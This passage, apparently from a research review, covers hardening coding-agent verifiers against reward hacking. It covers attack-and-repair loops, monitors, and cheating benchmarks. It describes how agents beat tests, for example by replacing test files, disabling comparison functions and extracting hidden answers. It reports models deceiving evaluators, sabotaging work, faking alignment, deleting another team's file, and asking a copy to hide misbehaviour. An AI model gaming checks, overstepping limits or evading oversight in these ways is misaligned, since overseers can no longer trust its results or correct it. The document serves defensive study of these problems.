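| SETA | After separation | 96.3% | 62.8% | 39.1% | 95.1% |
| SETA | After the loop | 90.3% | 35.1% | 15.9% | 74.2% |

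Separation, which included external timing on KernelBench, helped much less on SETA, where many verifiers accept a report or file that merely looks right. The loop also hurt honest work most on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's benign solve rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

### The Astropy task, repair by repair

The Astropy task shows why the loop attacks again after each repair. The agent has to correct a calculation about how parts of a combined mathematical model depend on their inputs. These are the repairs that followed separation:

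| Repair | What it closed |
|---|---|
| Accept only the source file that needed fixing, and add tests that belong to the verifier | Replacing the genuine tests |
| Compare results with a new function instead of one from NumPy, a numerical library | Disabling NumPy's comparison function |
| Write the comparisons directly into the tests | Overwriting the new function |
| Check the results independently | Supplying invented answers for the test cases |
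| Require every test to run to completion | Skipping tests or ending the program early |

For comparison, the researchers took the same separated verifier, collected a set of attacks and repaired it once. The repair also added new tests, but these relied on NumPy's comparison functions, and nobody attacked the repaired verifier before the final evaluation. Given the source code, Claude Opus 5 beat this verifier in all three attempts, but it failed all three times against the version from the loop.

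Running the submitted code in a separate process, as in the procedure for the prime task, would probably have blocked all the attacks on the comparison functions. The fixer instead dealt with each attack separately, and a person reading the sequence of repairs may spot the common cause sooner than the fixer.

### Many rounds against one large repair

Across all 102 tasks, Claude Opus 5 with access to the source had a success rate of 83.3% after the single repair and 63.1% after the full loop. Zeng and colleagues emphasise a smaller gap, using a rate of 72.5% for the single repair, but that figure comes from a version without validation, which had a benign solve rate of only 83.0%. The loop also had a larger budget, $1.45 per task compared with $0.24 for the single repair, so repeated attack may not explain the whole difference.

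The first rounds of repair reduce hacking the most. When Claude Opus 5 could see the verifier's source code, its hacking success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. Without the code, the rate fell to 13.1% after five rounds and 12.1% after 15. Five rounds may be enough for a verifier that stays secret, but one that will become public needs more, and 15 were too few for these tasks.

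### What each part contributes

Zeng and colleagues also ran the loop with parts removed. Each row gives Claude Opus 5's results on Terminal-Bench.

| Version of the loop | Benign solve rate | Attack without sight of the verifier | Attack with hints | Attack with full source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Hacker can't read the verifier | 93.8% | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% |
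| Output specification stays fixed | 93.8% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% |
| No separation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| No replay of stored solutions | 87.6% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 65.7% |
| No fresh solver | 91.5% | 9.8% | 5.2% | 73.2% |
| No reviewer | 93.5% | 13.7% | 7.8% | 66.3% |
| No validation at all | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

When the agent and the verifier shared a container, published exploits still worked in 82.0% of attempts after 15 rounds of repair. This supports the explanation for the weak June result on Terminal-Bench.

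Removing all validation made the verifier stop about six more of every 100 attacks with full source access, but also reject about 200 more of every 1,000 honest attempts. Most of the increase in rejected honest attempts occurred within two rounds. An attack success rate is therefore meaningless without the benign solve rate, since a verifier that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero.

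The three validation checks are partly redundant. Removing any one of them harmed honest work far less than removing all three. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

### What a failed search proves

The "robust" label means that one model's attack failed three times. If those failures were independent, the same calculation as for mutants shows that the attack could still work up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence.

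Repeating the rounds makes a false "robust" label more likely, because the loop stops at the first round in which every attack fails. If every version of a verifier has a flaw that the hacker exploits in half its attempts, all three attempts in a round have a 12.5% chance of failing. Over ten rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is about 74%. These figures assume independent attempts, whereas a real hacker learns from its failures, but three attempts are still too few for a final test. A builder can keep three attempts per round within the loop and then run a much longer search on the finished verifier, preferably with a different model. Ruling out a success rate above 5% takes 59 attempts that all fail, and the result applies only to the attacker used.

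A failed replay of an old exploit shows only that the recorded route is closed. Luo and colleagues distinguish this from closing every route that new attempts find to the same information. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a repair removed the later commits, and the old command no longer retrieved anything. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and one of seven new runs found it. After the researchers deleted the copy, no run in the next round reached the protected content.

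Repairs also have to change something the grading system uses. Another task's settings named the commit containing the fix in a field that the system never executed, so editing that field would not have blocked any attack.

### Relying on a model as judge

A model classifies each successful attack as a hack or an honest solution. If it labels an honest solution as a hack, the fixer tries to block correct work, though validation may catch the error. If it misses a hack, the flaw never reaches the fixer.

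There is better evidence on how often these judges make false accusations than on how often they miss hacks. In the Terminal Wrench audit, the researchers checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack and found no false accusations. They report no similar check of the attempts that the judge labeled honest. In the October evaluation, GPT-5.6-Sol judged every attack, including its own.

Hacks are easier to detect when the judge can read the attacker's reasoning. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the Terminal Wrench records for suspicious behaviour, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of the hacks when the records included the reasoning, but only 44% when they showed just the actions and their results. Judging in the loop is easier than monitoring ordinary agents, because a hacker with permission to cheat has little reason to hide it. Zeng and colleagues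 also instruct their judge to trust the verifier's output over the hacker's account.

### Repairs that reject honest work

In the June study, the benign solve rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though the solver had passed after every accepted repair. One task asked the agent to debug a logistic regression. Hackers had faked the signal that the calculation had finished, so the fixer added a comparison with reference values. This blocked the fake but also rejected honest solutions that added a standard correction term.

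Loosening a repair can reopen the flaw it fixed. Partway through the KernelBench run, published exploits succeeded in 5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts, but no honest solution passed. When the researchers relaxed the two over-strict defences in that version, the benign solve rate rose to 98%, but the attack success rate rose to 41%. The same change was safe in the final version only because later repairs blocked the attacks it let through. Builders should rerun the attacks after loosening a check.

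Fewer attempts may pass after a repair because the repair is too strict or because it removed a shortcut. Luo and colleagues repaired a task in which agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from its parts. Three models had each downloaded a ready-made description. After the researchers blocked the network, only one of nine new attempts passed, because the task was hard without the download. Replaying known honest solutions helps tell the two cases apart, since a good repair still accepts them.

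### Cost and coverage

Zeng and colleagues estimate model costs of $1.45 per task for Terminal-Bench, $1.65 for SETA and $4.42 for KernelBench. Hardening all 1,376 SETA tasks would therefore cost about $2,300. These estimates exclude some judge and reviewer calls, the preparation of stored solutions and the computers that ran the tasks. Zhong and colleagues put the total cost of the June study at about $5,000, including the experiments and final evaluations.

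Coverage is a bigger limitation than cost. Of the 241 SETA tasks in Terminal Wrench, only 155 passed the initial checks. The others either lacked a reference solution that worked after separation or were too hard for the small model. Agents tend to cheat more on hard tasks, so the loop may skip some of the verifiers that most need repair. A stronger solver or a person has to handle those.

### Repair during training

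Some developers already attack and repair their training environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that searched prepared tasks for leaks and other flaws. The agent found many flaws that the developers had not seen in training, and each round of repairs exposed more. The developers continued until the agent found no successful exploit in any environment.

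The agent in training is another source of attacks. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on another model trained by reinforcement learning, calls that agent "the most thorough auditor", because many kinds of flaw first appeared in its runs rather than in code reviews.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao et al., 2026) describes a repair system based on this idea. When a passing attempt looks like a hack, a second model repairs the task for later attempts. The agent keeps its reward for the flagged attempt, which is meant to avoid teaching it to hide its hacks. The system accepts a repair only if it preserves the task, makes the flagged attempt fail and still accepts known honest solutions.

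These conditions also protect against false alarms. If the flagged attempt was honest, a repair meets the conditions only if it rejects that attempt while accepting other honest solutions. No repair can do this if all honest solutions behave alike under the tests, though an unusually slow one might behave differently. In the experiment, the conditions blocked all 448 repairs triggered by false alarms.

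The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 256 Python tasks and then tested it on 120 others.

| Treatment | Training attempts that cheated | New tasks solved within eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Zero reward for flagged attempts | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Discard flagged attempts | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair each task separately before training | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training and copy repairs to similar tasks | 0.05% | 41.7% |
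| Repair during training and copy repairs to similar tasks | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Copying repairs between tasks made the largest difference. Before training, repairing each task separately fixed only nine of the 256, while copying the repairs raised that to 192. Repair during training fixed all 256, including two groups of tasks whose flaws the untrained model had never exploited. On the 120 new tasks, however, its advantage over repair before training with copying was only six tasks, which could be chance.

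The experiment suited this method. Lu and colleagues built the tasks in eight groups, each with its own kind of flaw, so a repair for one task often worked for the rest of its group. They also gave the model 3,000 examples of cheating before reinforcement learning began. Real collections of tasks are less uniform, and they did not test agents that work over many steps.

Repair was much less effective on a model that had already learned to cheat. Cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two training steps, but the model still cheated in 85.7% of attempts on new tasks with unrepaired verifiers. Developers should therefore harden environments before training and keep repairing them as the agent finds new flaws.

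## Whether hardening keeps up with stronger models

Continual repair works only if builders find flaws about as fast as models learn to exploit them. The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed verifier can achieve this. The argument has four premises:

1. A verifier checks a proxy for what a person wants, such as a set of tests.
2. Stronger models find more ways to satisfy the proxy without doing what the person wants.
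3. When a builder closes one of these ways, a model in training searches for others.
4. As models improve, producing a plausible solution becomes easier than checking it.

The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier as the model improves.

The premise about proxies is the easiest to accept. A bug report leaves out conventions that the maintainers take for granted, and people often discover what they wanted only when they see a result they dislike. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. The theorem adds little support, because a verifier can require the agent to submit a proof with its code, and checking a proof is routine. The statement to prove is short and exact for `is_prime`, but nobody has written one for most software, and any attempt would be another proxy.

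According to the team, a good verifier must be cheap enough to use at scale, measure something close to what the person wants, and be hard to game. Each common kind lacks at least one of these qualities.

| Verifier | Cheap at scale | Close to what the person wants | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

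"Fairly" is generous to unit tests, since the BenchJack exploits passed most benchmarks by attacking the software around the tests.

### Shortcuts that still pay after hardening

The Qwen team's evidence that closing some exploits leads models to look for others comes from its own training tasks. The team had already removed later commits from the project histories and cut off network access where tasks didn't need it. It then compared the pass rates of attempts that showed each suspect behaviour. The average pass rate for all attempts was 60.0%.

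| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Writing code only for the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Altering tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
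| Altering the grading setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Only attempts in which the agent looked for an existing fix elsewhere passed more often than average. The team infers that hardening had removed most of the benefit of the other shortcuts. That is plausible, but agents may tamper with tests mainly when they are already failing, which would lower the pass rate of those attempts even if tampering helped. Comparing results on the same tasks before and after hardening would provide stronger evidence.

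The team then added a monitor to the training of one model, Qwen-Turbo. The monitor checks each attempt's commands, network use and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, and a match reduces the reward. At regular intervals, a reviewing agent reads recent attempts and adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Passed without a flag | Passed with a flag | Passed in total |
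|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 50.7% | 23.8% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 66.3% | 0.8% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 33.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | 50.3% | 0.1% | 50.4% |

The monitored model has the lower total on every benchmark, so a developer who looked only at ordinary scores would have chosen the unmonitored model, which cheats. The same monitor was used to count clean passes, so any shortcut it missed counts as one. But the monitored model's total fell by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, which probably wouldn't have happened if it had only learned to hide its shortcuts. Part of the rise in clean passes must come from tasks that the unmonitored model could have solved without shortcuts but didn't.

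These results support the premise that closing an exploit redirects the model's search. They also show that a verifier can keep up with a model for the length of a training run if someone keeps updating the verifier.

### Whether checking falls behind

Checking is hardest when an agent writes a whole project from a general description, because nobody has tests for every feature. For such tasks, the Qwen team built an evaluator agent that turns the description into a checklist, examines the project and gives it a score. The team compared these scores with the results of the original projects' tests.

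Early versions of the evaluator judged code by reading it without running it, repaired bugs in the code they were grading, or excused failed tests. With more detailed instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. Adding still more rules lowered that rate to 59.6%.

The choice of evaluator model also mattered. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best project 70.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. Even the best evaluator was wrong on about 30% of the tasks. But the results weaken the premise that checking must fall behind as coding agents improve, because developers can use better models as evaluators too.

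The verifier's method also matters. When the team trained models to build web pages, judges that read the code and looked at screenshots scored longer code higher, so the models wrote longer and longer code. A judge that interacted with the page in a browser avoided this problem.

Redirecting a model's search can also be worthwhile if the remaining routes are much harder. A filter that blocks known commands leaves many easy alternatives. If the expected answers are on another machine, the agent has to break out of its sandbox to read them. OpenAI's models broke out of theirs in July 2026, but they needed a flaw in a shared server to do it. The argument is therefore convincing about fixed verifiers, but it doesn't show that builders who keep repairing them must lose. In the hacker-fixer experiments, a small model's repairs stopped many attacks by stronger models, though many still succeeded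 when the attacker could read the verifier.

### An estimate of 11 hours or 270

The evaluation group METR has some of the best evidence that capable models cheat on hard tasks. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the work, or to appear to have completed it. Some runs on long tasks that looked successful were cheats. The agents were much worse at stealth and at anticipating an adversary than at engineering, which helps builders who actively look for attacks.

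In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The evaluators' estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how they counted the runs in which it cheated. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

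| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts runs where the model cheated as failures, which underrates a model that could have done the work honestly, but counting them as successes overrates a model that couldn't. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust, so it used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

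The evaluation covers one model, and the evaluators believe that the prompt and task wording also affect the rate. It doesn't show that cheating rises with ability. AISI found no clear link between the two, and Thaman's comparison of two related DeepSeek models points to differences in training. There is better evidence that models are becoming more skilled at cheating. Rogero notes that several sources describe exploits that are more complex and have more steps than before.

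### Lower rates in the newest models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, has found very low rates of cheating in some recent models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark that measures how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The company keeps the test items private so that models can't learn them in training.

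| Model | Runs with cheating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Faisal |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

Greater ability does not inevitably lead to more cheating. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the lowest cheating rates, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5.

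The benchmark defines cheating broadly, counting both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures are also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

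A low cheating rate on this benchmark is weak evidence that verifiers have improved, because it measures what agents do on ordinary tasks. The hardening experiments tested what agents can do when told to cheat. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but when given the source code and told to cheat, it beat hardened Terminal-Bench verifiers in 63.1% of attempts. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a developer who relies on a model choosing not to cheat can lose that protection with the next model, or when a user's prompt pushes the agent harder to pass.

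### What a rate means over a hundred tasks

Even a low rate adds up over many tasks. If hacks were independent across tasks, the chance of at least one in 100 tasks would be 1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or about 55%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. It would be 98% for Claude Fable 5.2, and a hack would be practically certain for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Opus 5.5, the ends of the confidence interval for its hacking rate give chances of 70% and more than 99.9%.

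The assumption that tasks are independent is doubtful, since one exploit may work on every task that shares a verifier. A score of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could also mean that the agent cheats in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. A team with 100 tasks should then expect about 20 hacks if all of them resemble that one scenario, and none if no task does.

Agents that see one another's work aren't independent either. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect carried over when agents moved to a new problem with an empty team record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

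When hacks cluster this way, more batches of tasks contain none and a few contain many. So a builder who finds one hack should check the other tasks that use the same verifier, and any agents that had access to the same record. The hack rate on scenarios that resemble the builder's own tasks is more useful than the average over all scenarios.

### Better aims or better guesses about the grader

A model may cheat less because it has learned to do what users want, or because it has learned to recognise when someone is likely to check. Both kinds of model would behave the same way in a test they recognise, but the second would be more likely to cheat when it believes nobody will check, which is when a verifier matters most.

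One way to separate them is to tell the model that it is in a test and change nothing else. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot, a task designed to tempt the model to cheat. The added line described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
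| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 avoided cheating only because the user wouldn't want it, the line should have made little difference. But the line may have worked as an instruction by implying that both the agent's conduct and its result counted. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor, though it may have suspected a test anyway. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice chose the honeypot and the line because they seemed likely to be revealing, so the effect may be a different size elsewhere.

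On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. peralice at first took some of Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grading errors because the model's explanations sounded honest. But the numbers in those explanations differed slightly from the ones in the code, and the difference was material. A judge has to check the agent's explanation against the code, or it would miss cases like these.

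Anthropic's tests also suggest that its models increasingly act on the belief that they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated conversations and tasks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this belief shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the records, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

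A September revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It reports on what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, a model's written reasoning about how its work will be graded or rewarded.

Some cheating may result more from models misjudging what the task allows than from their aims or from detection. Rogero quotes Thaman's finding that in 72% of reward hacking runs, the model explicitly justifies the exploit in its reasoning, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving. Clearer instructions would help in such cases, as they did when Ludwig and colleagues told agents to write their own solutions.

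METR finds it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because if OpenAI's monitoring detects these faults, it would probably also detect more dangerous ones. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to hide them. OpenAI reported one incident in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

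If high and low rates can both be bad signs, a rate alone is weak evidence of a model's aims. A low rate is more informative if the developer has also planted known cheats and confirmed that the monitor catches them, and if the rate stays low in ordinary use. METR points out that outsiders can't check this without deep access to a developer's systems. It has had such access once, when one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that they would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Monitoring is therefore much more effective while models still write out their plans.

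### What leaky environments teach

A verifier that accepts hacks in training can affect more than the model's scores on similar tasks. In a study of this effect published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers first taught a model about possible hacks, either through invented documents or through its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because the verifiers were hackable.

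Once the model was hacking in more than 2% of attempts, its scores for misaligned behaviour rose on all six of the study's evaluations, none of which rewarded hacking. The scores didn't rise in a comparison run that used the same environments but penalised hacking. Reading the documents hadn't raised them before the training began either, so the increase came from rewarding hacks.

According to Longterm Wiki, an automatically written reference site, the model sabotaged work in 12% of cases and pretended to share its developer's goals in 50%. The sabotage result matters for hardening because the task was to help write code for detecting reward hacking. Developers should be wary of building or repairing verifiers with a model that learned to cheat in an exploitable environment.

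The study shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers made hacking easy to learn. The production models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed little or none of the wider misbehaviour, even though METR had caught Sonnet 3.7 altering grading code. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar effect without reinforcement learning. Models trained on examples of fairly harmless hacks became more willing to use hacks that required serious harm and evading oversight. The paper lists as a limitation that the models may have realised they were in a test.

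Anthropic research from August 2026 again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, as Faisal reports. In the same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged it "very unlikely" that its current models had severe, pervasive faults that nobody had noticed, but only "somewhat unlikely" that their training had produced hidden pervasive misalignment. The "very unlikely" judgement therefore also depends on experience with earlier models and on tests of the finished models. The report acknowledges that the finished models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

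The November study also tried a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable in this environment. The model still learns to hack, but it no longer learns that it is breaking a rule, so it should be less likely to break rules elsewhere. According to Longterm Wiki, this reduced misaligned behaviour by 75% to 90%.

Permitting hacks in the prompt doesn't remove all of the wider misbehaviour, and the model still gets practice at finding and exploiting flaws. It also learns less about the real task, because hacks still earn the reward. If a later prompt seems to give the same permission, for example by making a passing score the only goal, the model may well use the hacks it has learned. Many models also keep looking for published fixes in sealed environments where there are none. Permission in the prompt may limit the damage from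 leaks a developer has missed, but developers still need to repair the leaks they know about.
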